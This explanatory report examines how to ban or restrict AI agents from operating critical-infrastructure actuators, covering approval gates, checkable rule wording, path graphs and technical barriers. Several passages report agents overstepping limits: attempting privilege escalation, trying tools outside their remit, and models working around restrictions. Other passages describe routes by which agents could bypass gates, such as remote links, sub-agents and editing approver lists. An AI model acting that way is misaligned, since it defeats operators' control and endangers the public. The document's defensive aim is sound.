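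A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have spent longer on each because many people can review targets in parallel. If 50 people were working at any time, each would have 72 minutes per target. Much of the work also happens earlier. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says the United States has built its lists of fixed targets over decades, and that reviewers normally check them again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. To work out the actual review time, an outsider would need to know how many reviewers there were and when they started.

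On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says satellite images from 2016 show the school fenced off from the compound, with its own entrance.

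Accounts of the cause differ. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from a kind of human error common in wartime. Albergotti's sources also blamed people, saying they had missed both the changes in the satellite images and public information about the school. The sources thought AI would have been less likely to make that mistake.

In September, Bloomberg published a different account, based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, reports that Bloomberg's account cited flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed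 a human had made the final decision.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. They agree that the information about the site was badly out of date, and Maven could have recommended the site from the same old record that a person used to approve it. If Petraeus is right, a person did authorise the strike, so a rule requiring human approval would have made no difference. It is unclear whether reliance on AI led people to skip a check they would otherwise have made, and the Pentagon hasn't published the findings that might settle this.

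Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This use of AI could help. The Decoder mentions a proposal to automatically check targets against public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to review. This would give the reviewer a source outside the military's own database.

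### When there is no time to ask anyone

Some control loops are too fast for any approval step. A person takes about a fifth of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and a protection relay should act sooner than that. Understanding a fault takes a person far longer. An agent would also be too slow, and it would be much harder to test than a relay.

Bainbridge concluded that a plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, to failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. She also recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. She would leave a shutdown to people only if they can safely take several minutes to work out what is happening.

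A fast loop that runs on fixed logic still depends on human judgement, which engineers exercise beforehand when they choose the relay's settings and test them against recorded and simulated faults. They can take a week over this and ask a colleague to check their work.

### What makes an approval real?

The simplest way to give approvers enough time is to limit the number of requests. If two approvers work separately and each needs three minutes per request, the agents should be able to send at most 40 requests an hour, and preferably about 30, after which they have to wait.

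The approver also needs information that didn't come through the agent, such as a reading from a separate gauge or a phone call to the repair crew. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. For the most serious commands, an operator should therefore write down what they would do before seeing the agent's proposal. This is too slow for 40 requests an hour but reasonable for two or three a day.

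A "no" button alone doesn't give someone the authority to refuse. If refusing requires a written explanation and approving takes one click, tired people will approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Refusing should therefore be at least as easy as approving, and managers shouldn't punish people for refusing requests that turn out to be harmless.

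An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, proposes several measures for officers who may have 90 seconds to approve a strike, including a second approver for the riskiest strikes and a set of questions for the legal officer. One question is whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. The article also reminds officers that they can say no. Nobody seems to have tested these proposals yet, but a grid operator could adapt them easily.

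Finally, somebody has to decide in advance what happens if the approver doesn't answer. The request should normally expire, leaving fixed logic in control. A petrol tank's inlet valve can stay shut, while on a power grid the conventional dispatch program should take over. The worst choice is to approve unanswered requests automatically after, say, five minutes, because with a four-hour queue nearly all of them would go ahead unread.

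A plant can test its approvers much as it tests a shutdown valve, by sending them dangerous requests that can't run. If they catch 29 out of 29, the plant can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of such requests, provided the planted ones resemble real ones. At one test a week, that takes about seven months. The tests should continue after that, because people may pay more attention when they know the next request could be a test. Bainbridge warned against faking computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. Some distrust of an agent is healthy, but too many planted requests would add to the approvers' workload. If approvers keep missing one kind of planted request, the plant should stop the agent from making requests of that kind, because telling people to concentrate harder is unlikely to work.

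## How can a ban be written so that it can be checked?

An approval step protects an actuator only if everyone agrees which commands need approval. Suppose a law said "no AI in critical systems", and an inspector visited a transmission substation to check compliance. The relays run fixed logic, which might count as AI under CISA's broad definition. One relay also has a small trained model that detects broken lines lying on dry ground. A contractor's laptop has a coding assistant that helped write the relay settings. A forecasting agent 200 km away affects how much power flows through the lines but has no connection to the building.

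The inspector could report four violations, one, or none. A second inspector might disagree, and nobody could say who was right, because the law doesn't define "AI", "in" or "critical". For a ban to be checkable, two competent inspectors who see the same site should reach the same answer.

### The parts of the rule

| What the ban must settle | Too vague to check | Checkable at a substation |
|---|---|---|
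| Which software | "AI" | Any program that is not on a list of approved versions |
| Which actuators | "Critical systems" | The 12 breakers and 40 relays on a numbered list |
| Which acts | "Control" | Opening, closing or blocking a device, or changing its settings, program or access rights |
| Who grants exceptions | "Where appropriate" | The regulator, in writing, for one device and a fixed period |
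| What happens in an emergency | "Unless necessary" | No software gains access; operators and fixed logic carry on |

If the rule lists the software that may act, as in the first row, the inspector only has to compare the installed versions with the list and doesn't have to define an AI agent on site. Somebody still has to decide what belongs on the list, but they can take months and consult the manufacturer. A sensible test would admit fixed logic, along with narrow models that take set inputs, give one kind of answer, use no tools and don't learn in service. This test could admit the relay that detects fallen lines while still excluding agents.

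Regulators can use the six tests for a flat ban to decide which actuators to list, and after that compliance should be judged only against the list. A list works badly for large numbers of small devices, such as home batteries, which need the cap on switchable power proposed earlier.

The banned acts have to include blocking a device, because a blocked relay looks normal until the next fault. They also have to include changing access rights, or an agent could give itself permission to do the others.

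Someone outside the site should approve any exceptions, since the plant manager is under the most pressure to grant them. Emergency exceptions need the same care, because an owner who may suspend the ban in an emergency will also tend to decide what counts as one. An agent's record in normal operation is also least relevant when operators are overloaded, which is when people may be tempted to let it take over.

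### Should the ban name a technology or an effect?

Diplomats have argued about a similar choice since 2014 in talks on autonomous weapons. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares 12 official definitions. Britain's required a system that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". France's required a total absence of human supervision, and France added that no such weapon existed yet. China's listed five features, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A government could support a ban under any of these definitions without giving up any weapon it owned.

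The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) instead defined the weapons by what they do: select and attack targets without human intervention. The UN expert group in Geneva, the GGE on LAWS, took a similar approach in its *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally agreeing to cover weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The wording doesn't mention AI, learning or understanding. The chair's June 2026 version kept the same three verbs, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Nigeria praised the definition as functional and technologically neutral, according to a United Nations transcript. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) called it workable and warned against narrowing it.

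Delegates have argued over single words. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, reports that the chair replaced "user" with "operator" and put "identify" back in. Progress on the wording has not produced a treaty. In November, countries agreed only to open a path towards an agreement, and the United States and Russia remain reluctant to accept binding rules, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

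Two of the arguments made in Geneva and Washington also apply to control rooms. Under the experts' text, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator has set its target parameters. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that this includes a weapon that picks its own targets within a class. Similarly, an operator who tells an agent to "keep the voltage in range" has set a parameter, but the agent still chooses which breaker to open. A ban should therefore state that a general instruction is not human authorisation.

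The other argument is that an approval can become outdated. Just Security describes a hypothetical commander who approves a strike on a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one. An operator's approval of a switching order has the same problem if another line trips afterwards, so an authorisation should lapse when the state of the grid changes.

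A ban defined by effect can also cover too much. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radars by itself since the early 1990s, and is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security. At the substation, a rule that no software may open a breaker without a person would outlaw the protection relays. The best approach seems to be to define the barred acts by their effect and exempt a list of approved software.

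### A drawing of what can change what

A ban also has to cover agents that reach an actuator through other systems. One way to find them is to draw the site as a graph. Each program and device is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means the first can change the second, including its inputs, settings, program or access rights.

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) uses such graphs for computer security. One example is an encryption device, where messages may pass from the private side to the public network only through the encryption unit. (Address headers use a separate bypass because the network has to read them.) A rule that lets an agent affect a breaker only through a person has the same structure.

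On such a drawing, a ban can have one of three strengths:

1. **No direct command.** No arrow runs straight from an agent to a protected actuator.
2. **No path without human authorisation.** Every route from an agent to the actuator passes through a gate, where a person must approve the specific change.
3. **No influence at all.** The actuator does the same thing whatever the agent does.

The first is easy to check but also easy to get around. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes a loop for running data centres, networks and energy systems in which agents make the decisions and separate execution systems carry them out. Agents in that loop could decide everything without ever commanding an actuator. Rushby warned more generally that a system can satisfy access rules to the letter and still be obviously insecure.

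You can check the second by deleting the gates from the drawing and following the arrows from each agent. If any path still reaches a protected actuator, the site fails. A computer can do this for thousands of devices in under a second, so most of the work is making sure no arrows are missing. The gates must also be on the list of protected devices, because an agent that can edit the list of approvers can approve its own requests.

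Passing this test shows only that there is a gate on every route. A gate that opened for one approved change and then stayed open would still pass, but it would protect nothing. Rushby describes an early attempt to verify real systems in much the same way, by removing the permitted channels and proving that the remaining parts were isolated. Other researchers later found a subtle flaw in it. Rushby says that what the components on the permitted channels must do is a separate problem.

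### Why "no influence at all" usually fails

The third strength is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). Its best-known use is in military secrecy, but it can also protect equipment. In *Formalization of security*, Barthe (2026) gives the rule that components an attacker may have corrupted must not affect trusted ones.

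Take any possible history of what everyone at the site did. Delete the agent's actions and run the rest again. Noninterference means that

actuator(history) = actuator(history without the agent's actions)

for every possible history.

Now suppose an agent forecasts demand of 50,000 MW and the dispatch program schedules that much generation. Without the agent, the program would have used a conventional forecast of 49,600 MW and the generators would have run differently, so the agent has interfered. The only way to comply would be for the dispatch program to ignore the forecast. But a forecast is useful only if it influences the decision, so there would then be no reason to have the agent.

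Limiting the agent's influence is more realistic. The dispatch program could stay within 0.5% (248 MW in this case) of the conventional forecast. A badly wrong agent could then do much less damage. But if 50,000 MW was right, the program would schedule only 49,848 MW, losing part of the benefit.

Noninterference is also hard to check at a real site. A day's log can't prove it, because the log doesn't show what would have happened without the agent. But a single log can show a breach of the second strength, as a command with no matching approval. Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference* call the definition elegant and natural but say the model may be difficult to apply to real systems.

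Language models add randomness, so researchers have to compare probabilities instead of single outcomes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) aims to prove this probabilistic form of noninterference for a small formal language that describes AI agents. *PACE* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, uses noninterference as a point of comparison but says it is "not a property we claim". This research mostly tries to stop untrusted data from steering an agent or secrets from leaking out of it. A ban on agents is a different problem because it treats the agent itself as untrusted.

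The strictest ban can still work where the actuator doesn't depend on anything an agent produces. A relay measures the current directly, and its settings rarely change, so its owner could have engineers choose them without AI. The nuclear warning channel without machine learning, proposed earlier, would be another example.

### Two agents, two gates and a remote link

Suppose a grid company uses two agents. One forecasts demand every hour. The other prepares new relay settings on an engineering workstation, the computer from which staff load settings into relays. The arrows run like this:

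- Forecasting agent → dispatch program → generation control → generators
- Maintenance agent → engineering workstation → relay settings

Neither agent sends commands directly to an actuator, so the company complies with a ban on direct commands before it has installed any gates. But without gates, a bad forecast or settings file would still affect what the actuators do.

The company now requires an operator to approve each forecast before the dispatch program accepts it, and an engineer to approve settings before the workstation loads them. Deleting those two approval steps from the drawing leaves no path from either agent to a critical control loop.

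A year later, a supplier gives the maintenance agent a remote link to generation control, so that it can restart the program after a crash. This adds a third route:

- Maintenance agent → generation control → generators

Neither gate is on it. The agents' instructions have not changed and both gates still work, but the company no longer complies with the second strength.

Moving the first gate from the dispatch program to generation control solves the problem, because the forecasting agent's route and the remote link both pass through generation control. The workstation keeps its own gate.

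| Arrangement | No direct command | No path without human authorisation | No influence at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | Met | Failed on both routes | Failed |
| Gates at dispatch program and workstation | Met | Met | Failed |
| Same gates, plus the remote link | Met | Failed on the new route | Failed |
| Gates at generation control and workstation, plus the remote link | Met | Met | Failed |

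The last column never changes because people approve what the agents have proposed, so the agents still influence the result.

Moving the first gate takes more staff time. Generation control would still send its corrections automatically every few seconds, but a person would have to approve each change to its targets. Dispatch produces 12 plans an hour, compared with one forecast an hour. At three minutes per plan, the approver would be busy for 36 minutes of every hour. The company could instead leave the first gate where it was and add a third on the remote link, where approvals would rarely be needed. Or it could remove the link and have a person restart the program.

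### Code, sub-agents, updates and habit

Some agents can affect an actuator long after they have stopped running. If the maintenance agent writes new logic for a relay, that logic may run for 20 years after the agent is switched off. A ban on AI-written code would be very hard to check, because nobody can reliably tell from a finished program who wrote it. Regulating the installation is easier. A person should authorise one exact version for one device, after tests that the agent can't alter. That approval covers every trip decision the relay will make, so it justifies days of work.

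An agent could also act through something else, such as a second agent it starts or a ten-line script it writes to open the breaker. A rule based only on the type of software would allow the script because it is fixed logic. Anything that an agent starts, instructs or gives a password to should therefore count as part of that agent. Sub-agents that appear and vanish within seconds can't be drawn individually, but one point on the drawing can represent them all if none can ever have more access than the agent that started it. If two separate agents can send each other instructions, the drawing needs arrows between them.

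A list of approved versions catches most AI that a supplier adds in an update, because the new version isn't on the list. It doesn't catch changes made elsewhere. For example, a relay-management program might use a model on the supplier's servers, which the supplier could replace overnight without changing a file at the substation. *PACE* raises the related point that auditing the descriptions that tell agents how to use a tool can't cover every case, because an agent's behavior also depends on the request, the data it receives and any text an attacker has inserted. Software that relies on a remote model should therefore stay off the list. Checking every update will delay some security fixes, so a regulator would need a fast procedure for fixes that add no new functions.

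If operators have accepted all of an agent's last 500 switching proposals, the agent may in practice be deciding everything, even though the drawing shows an approval gate. You can't tell from the acceptance rate, since a careful operator would also accept 500 good proposals. Ahn points out that a high rate of corrections doesn't prove good oversight either. The planted requests described earlier are a better test, and a ban can include a pass mark. If approvers haven't shown that they catch at least 90% of the planted requests, the inspector should treat the gate as if it weren't there.

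### From a broad principle to a clause

Ahn's forbidden-boundary proposal of November 2026 begins with a broad rule that AI must not act on its own, without authority, in ways that seriously damage people's lives, dignity or basic rights, or that let it escape proper human control. Ahn admits that nobody can apply this rule mechanically, because terms such as "harm" and "human control" are too abstract. Each sector has to break it into rules that people can verify. For example, a rule for a business agent might forbid transfers to outside accounts without explicit authorisation.

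Ahn would write each rule as a record with 15 fields, including the software, the act, the device or account, the approver and the safe state. Every prohibition has to depend on an event that somebody can observe, not on the model's own assessment of whether it complied. If the gate can't determine whether a high-risk, irreversible act is permitted, it must block the act.

Some acts will violate the broad principle without breaking any of the specific rules. Ahn would disclose these as gaps in coverage instead of hiding them in an overall compliance score. In a law, the broad principle should probably state the purpose and guide revisions, while inspectors enforce only the specific rules.

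*SPA* (2026) notes that in security policies for AI agents, detailed rules for each tool can express more, but the protection then depends on people writing every rule correctly and leaving none out. Ahn's scheme is untested, with no working version and no data. Its four sample records cover confidential documents, payments, tampering with audits or policies, and clinical decisions, but not code that keeps running after the agent has gone.

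The model clause below combines the first two strengths for a single substation. Agents may draft changes, but a person must authorise and issue them. The time limits are illustrative. With this clause, the inspector could settle all four original cases. The relays and the fault-detecting model are legal if their versions are on List B. The settings the coding assistant helped write are legal if an engineer authorised them for each relay. The forecasting agent is outside the clause, and a rule for the dispatch centre would have to cover it.

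**Model clause**

1. List A names every circuit breaker, isolating switch, earthing switch and protection relay at the substation, and every gate that controls access to them.
2. List B names the software versions that may operate List A devices automatically. The regulator may add only fixed logic, or a trained model with set inputs, one kind of output, no tools and no learning in service.
3. No other software may open, close or block a List A device, or change its settings, program or access rights, directly or through another system. Anything that a program starts, instructs or gives credentials to counts as part of that program. Altering the power that flows through a line does not count as changing a device.
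4. Other software may draft a change. A qualified person may authorise and issue it after checking it against information that did not come from that software.
5. An authorisation covers one change to one device or, for a program, one tested version on one device. It lapses after 15 minutes, or sooner if the substation's switching state changes. A general instruction is not an authorisation, and neither is a failure to reply.
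6. An updated program may not run on a List A device until the regulator has added the new version to List B. Software that relies on a model outside the substation may not be on List B.
7. Only the regulator may grant an exception. It must be in writing and name the device, the software version and an end date no more than 30 days away.
8. An emergency gives no software additional access. List B software keeps running, and operators may shorten their own procedures, except for the locks and earthing connections that protect crews.
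9. The owner must keep an up-to-date drawing of everything that can change a List A device. A route that lets unlisted software change such a device without the authorisation in paragraph 4 is a breach, even if nobody has used it.

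## How can a ban be enforced by technical means?

The model clause forbids unlisted software to change a relay's settings, but something at the substation has to block the forbidden commands. The possible barriers range from having no cable that could carry a command to telling the agent not to use the cable. One way to compare them is by what would have to go wrong before a forbidden command took effect.

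| Barrier | What it blocks | What would have to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No connection or no credentials | Every direct command from the agent | Somebody adds a connection, or the agent obtains a password |
| One-way gateway | Every command sent back along that link | Somebody builds another route |
| Physical key switch | Changes to a controller's program | Somebody leaves the key turned |
| Limit wired into the equipment | Harm beyond the limit, whoever gives the command | The part wears out, or somebody removes it |
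| Enforcement point | Every command that its rules don't allow | A software flaw, a bad rule or a route around it |
| Instructions or training | Most forbidden commands the agent might try | The agent misreads them, or an attacker talks it round |

This ranking is rough, because a carelessly run site with no official connection may be worse protected than a carefully run one with a good enforcement point. Most plant operators would want several barriers at once.

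### Cutting the connection

An agent can't open a circuit breaker if no cable, radio link or chain of other computers connects them. If the agent has to share a network with the breaker, for instance to read measurements, the owner can still withhold the passwords or cryptographic keys that the equipment requires to accept a command. Permissive action links protect nuclear weapons in much the same way.

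Withholding credentials from an agent works only if the equipment requires them. According to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), most OT networks run without authentication or encryption. A controller on such a network will often act on any properly formed message that reaches it, so an agent can do nearly as much without a password as with one. In older plants, a ban therefore depends mainly on keeping the agent physically disconnected from the control network.

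Connections also tend to appear without anyone deciding to abandon the ban. A contractor may carry a file across on a USB stick, or a supplier may add a remote link. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance led by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, mentions unsecured radio links that may be missing from the network diagrams but are still part of the network's outer edge.

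Isolation takes staff time, because somebody has to drive to each substation to load settings or install a security fix. As a compromise, the NCSC suggests that links needed only occasionally be switched on for each job and off afterwards. A link that is on for two hours a month is on for 24 hours a year, which gives an outside attacker 1/365 of the time that a permanent link would. This helps much less against an agent already running on the computer at the other end, since it can wait for the link to be switched on.

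### One-way gateways

Many agents need to read from a plant but never to write to it. A one-way gateway, or data diode, enforces this limit physically. In a typical design, an optical fibre has a light source at the plant's end and only a detector at the other. Measurements flow out, but nothing can flow back because the far end cannot send light.

An engineer can set a firewall to pass only outgoing traffic, but a later mistake in its settings could reopen the return path. The NCSC points out that this cannot happen with a data diode, whose hardware carries data in only one direction. The NCSC also describes copying a plant's database of past readings through a one-way link to a second database outside the plant. An agent that predicts equipment failures could work entirely from that copy. In its 2025 guidance on AI, CISA also prefers pushing data out of the plant to giving an AI system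 lasting access into it.

A diode guarantees only that data flows in one direction. If the owner adds a second diode pointing inwards so that the agent can reply, the two make an ordinary two-way connection. And an operator may still act on the agent's bad advice.

Diodes have drawbacks besides the price of the hardware. The plant's computer gets no acknowledgement, so it can't tell whether a reading arrived, and nobody can make remote repairs through the link. Some useful agents can't work behind a diode. The forecasting agent from the previous section has to get its numbers into the dispatch program, so the owner must open an inbound path. That path should carry only something like 24 hourly figures in a fixed format. The NCSC recommends "known good" checks, which accept only data with the expected structure and values. These checks would reject a hidden program or a demand forecast of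 900,000 MW, but they would accept a forecast that was 2% too low.

### TRITON and the key switch

Many industrial controllers have a physical key switch. In the "Run" position, the controller runs its program, and in the "Program" position, engineers can replace it. If the switch is set to Run and the key is locked in a drawer, an agent on the network shouldn't be able to rewrite the logic, even if it has the passwords.

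Attackers got past this protection in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they moved from the company's ordinary computers to the plant's network and then to its safety-instrumented system, where they installed the TRITON malware on the safety controllers. The malware gave them complete remote control of the system that was supposed to shut the plant down in an emergency. The US government has attributed TRITON to a Russian state research institute.

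Luckily, bugs in the malware made several controllers detect an anomaly, and the plant shut itself down safely. Investigators then found the attack. If the malware had been better written, the attack might have gone unnoticed until the plant needed to shut down and didn't.

Eduard Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that the malware could deliver its payload only to a controller in Program mode, so somebody had apparently left the key in that position. Turning it back afterwards would not have helped. Chemical Facility Security News (2018) quotes an official analysis which found that the installed malware let an attacker change the controller in any key position, including Run. This was probably because the controller's own software enforced the key position, and the attackers had altered that software. A switch that physically breaks the circuit needed for writing would not have this weakness,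 so buyers should ask which kind they are getting.

No AI was involved, and the attackers had to write malware for one particular model of controller. An agent with legitimate access to an engineering workstation would not need such malware, because the workstation is designed to reprogram controllers. If the controller's key were set to Program, there might be no safeguard left to stop the agent from reprogramming it.

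Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* says that simple procedures against such attacks typically take very little investment. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises plants to remove and secure the key, and to show operators an alarm whenever the switch is at Program. The FBI also recommends regular audits of the keys, a separate network for the safety system, and one-way gateways for any program that needs the safety system's data. The main drawback is that someone has to go to the cabinet in person, which can mean a long drive if the site has no staff.

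### Limits in the equipment

A physical limit caps what a command can do, though it doesn't block the command. Suppose the level in a petrol tank rises by one percentage point a minute at full flow. If an agent mistakenly keeps filling the tank from 70%, it overflows after 30 minutes. If the owner fits a narrower section of pipe that halves the flow, the overflow takes an hour, and the agent can't widen the pipe. The drawback is that every delivery takes twice as long.

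Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, take a similar approach to agents that run experiments at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility in Illinois. They would treat an agent as a "fallible operator" and never as a safety controller. Because an agent might move a motor too far or too fast, or expose a sample for too long, they want limits on such actions set in the firmware (a device's built-in software) or in the control software beneath the agent. Where neither is possible, the limits should go into the fixed code of the agent's tools. A request outside the limits then fails before it reaches the hardware. The facility's existing machine protection and the operator's override still take priority.

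The TRITON attack showed that firmware is easier to change than a pipe. Du and colleagues also propose a separate gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. By default, the agent can read a named set of measurements and settings but change none of them, and staff can allow changes to individual settings when a task requires them. The gateway works the same way for any agent, and it still applies if the agent writes a script that tries to make its own connection. Du and colleagues also want a shared lock so that an agent and a scientist can't control the same instrument at once. The lock belongs in the control system, because one inside the agent's software would restrict only the agent.

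This advice comes from people who deploy such agents and includes no figures on how often the limits hold. A mistake at an X-ray instrument is also more likely to ruin an experiment than to black out a city, so the facility can accept the risks of learning by trial and error.

### Following two commands through an enforcement point

The gateway is a simple enforcement point, but a fuller one can distinguish between commands to the same plant. For example, a depot could let an agent move a tank's set point between 60% and 80% with an operator's approval, but never let it change the 90% trip level of the overflow protection.

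| Step | "Set point to 72%" | "Trip level to 110%" |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: which program sent it? | The depot's agent, so it passes | The depot's agent, so it passes |
| Permission: may this agent change this setting now? | Yes | No, so the enforcement point refuses |
| Limits: is the value in range? | Yes, 72% is between 60% and 80% | Not reached |
| Human authorisation | The operator approves this exact command | The operator gets no request |
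| Execution | The enforcement point sends it to the controller | Nothing goes to the controller |
| Record | An entry in the log | An entry in the log, and an alarm |

The system does not ask the operator to approve changes to the trip level, because a tired operator might agree. A ban that a supervisor can waive with one click only requires the agent to get approval first.

The limit has to apply to the final set point, not to the size of each change. Otherwise the agent could go from 70% to 94% in twelve harmless-looking steps of two percentage points.

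Binding an operator's approval to one command requires cryptography. The enforcement point shows the operator the tank's number, the old value and the new value on a screen that the agent can't alter. When the operator approves, a device the agent can't reach signs a digital fingerprint of that command, together with a serial number and an expiry time. If the agent then changed the new value from 72 to 78, the command would no longer match the fingerprint. The serial number prevents anyone from using the approval twice.

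Only the enforcement point holds the controller's password, so the agent never communicates with the controller directly. Commands can still be carried out twice. If the controller doesn't reply, a program may resend the command, but Du and colleagues warn that the equipment may have accepted the first one. Repeating "set point to 72%" does no harm, but repeating "raise the set point by two points" would take it to 74% instead of the intended 72%, so commands should always state the final value.

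### Why check every time and refuse by default?

An enforcement point that checks an agent's permission only at login will miss later changes. If the agent logs in at 8:00 and the supervisor withdraws its permission at 10:00, when a crew starts work on the fill line, the agent could still raise the set point and open the valve at 10:05.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that keeps relying on permissions it received at start-up. An attacker who takes over a scheduling tool the agent uses can therefore get into customers' accounts, and from there into billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking each request centrally, requiring fresh proof of identity before each privileged request, and refusing any agent that isn't on a trusted register.

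Refusing every command that isn't explicitly permitted makes mistakes easier to notice. Suppose software could change 400 settings at the depot, and 10 of them are dangerous. A list of forbidden settings has to include all 10. If one is left out, nobody will notice until an agent changes it. A list of permitted settings might include 15, and if one is left out, the agent's command fails and someone soon reports the problem. The difference is larger with new equipment. If the depot installed a pump with 30 settings, the agent could change all of them under the first list and none under the second.

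Refusing a command is safe only if something else keeps the tank under control. The fixed logic has to keep running, and operators need a separate way to operate the valve. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable" in operational technology. The agent must not be able to use this access, so the emergency password should be kept in a sealed envelope, not in a file on the network.

### Eight months of data from Microsoft

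The best figures on an enforcement point for agents come from *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, by Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft (July 2026). Their system controls more than 20 agents that help run the network of hundreds of data centres. It recorded no unauthorised writes in eight months. Checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average, and 99% took no more than 8.1 milliseconds.

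Before each use of a tool, the system runs six checks covering who is making the request, which tool and function they want to use, what values they supply and the circumstances of the request. If any check fails, the system refuses the request. An agent acts on behalf of a particular person and can never do more than that person is allowed to do.

The agents can't write to network devices. When an agent works out how to fix a fault, it passes the job to a "playbook", a fixed procedure that engineers wrote, reviewed and tested. Playbooks ran 1,474 times during the measurement period. The riskiest changes need approval from several people, and an agent can't start that process.

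The clean record is therefore evidence about the barrier rather than the agents, which did test it. Malik and colleagues report that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their remit because they hallucinated abilities they lacked. The system also blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain higher privileges. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a barrier that lets through about 6% of such attempts, and the count excludes any attempts that went undetected.

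"No unauthorised writes" also doesn't mean "no harmful writes". Running the right playbook on the wrong router would count as authorised.

### What a data centre can't show about a refinery

Cloud services normally check the identity of every caller, but most OT equipment doesn't. At a plant, one forgotten route around the enforcement point would let an agent bypass all six checks, so the owner has to decide where enforcement points are needed before buying any.

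Wrong refusals also matter more at a plant, where a command may be needed immediately, than in a data centre, where somebody can usually try again later. Microsoft's system refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, or one or two a day at about 450 agent operations daily. Malik and colleagues also admit that their design needs the person behind the agent to be logged in, which causes difficulties when something breaks outside office hours.

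Their filters look for patterns in a command's values, and they acknowledge that patterns can't express every condition. Physical plants have many conditions that a filter can't easily check. At the depot, for example, a filter can check that 72 is less than 80, but it can't easily work out that 72% is too high today because a delivery due at noon was measured in the wrong units.

Delay is probably the smallest problem. A few milliseconds don't matter for a set point, and protection relays don't depend on an agent to act. But Microsoft measured the delay in its own cloud, and it could be much longer for an old controller on a slow radio link.

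Microsoft can put a new rule into force within 30 seconds of its approval. In a plant, CISA expects a change to pass engineering, safety, operational and maintenance reviews, with a full backup before and after. That is slow, but the rules on a shutdown valve should not change in 30 seconds, because a mistake could spill petrol, and engineers cannot undo a spill by restoring the old configuration, as they often can with a router error.

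Microsoft and the X-ray facility ended up with similar designs. In both, agents can read a lot but make most changes through fixed routines, and components outside the agent decide what to refuse. The similarity is mildly encouraging, though neither design has faced a determined attack in public.

### Telling the agent not to

The easiest barrier to add is an instruction such as "never change the trip level". A developer can also train the model to refuse. Both methods can discourage harmful uses of commands that the other barriers let through.

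Du and colleagues don't count instructions to a model as enforceable boundaries, because the model may misinterpret or misapply them. An attacker can also hide contrary instructions in a document the agent reads. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

Instructions are still worth having because they leave fewer forbidden commands for the other barriers to stop. Suppose an agent without instructions would try 100 forbidden commands a year and the enforcement point misses 1 in 1,000, so that one gets through every ten years. If instructions prevent 99 of the 100 attempts, one gets through every 1,000 years. An attacker who can get the agent to ignore its instructions brings the figure back to ten years, so an owner shouldn't rely on the 1,000-year figure.

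### When the barrier is only software

A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 holds only if the enforcement point itself is sound. But it is a program, and an intruder may find a flaw in it before the owner does. AI now finds software flaws quickly, and in its 2025 guidance CISA expects AI-enabled attacks on plants to become more common as AI spreads.

Plants are often slow to install fixes because their equipment runs almost constantly, which leaves few chances to patch it. In 2022, the FBI warned that older versions of a safety controller were still in use, nearly four years after the manufacturer released a version that fixed the weakness that the TRITON malware exploited.

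An enforcement point should run on modern equipment at the edge of the plant's network, where staff can patch or replace it without stopping the process. The NCSC recommends this for boundary devices in general, and says that obsolete products should not serve as security controls. Owners can also use AI to search the enforcement point for flaws, which is easier if that point is a small program that does nothing else.

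A second software barrier may add little protection if it shares a weakness with the first. Suppose each barrier has a 5% chance in any year of a flaw that an intruder finds and uses before defenders do. If the two barriers have nothing in common, both fail in the same year about once in 400 years. If both run on the same operating system and the flaw is there, they fail together once in 20 years. Physical barriers such as key switches and optical data diodes avoid this shared weakness, because a flaw in the operating system can't turn a key or send light backwards through a diode.

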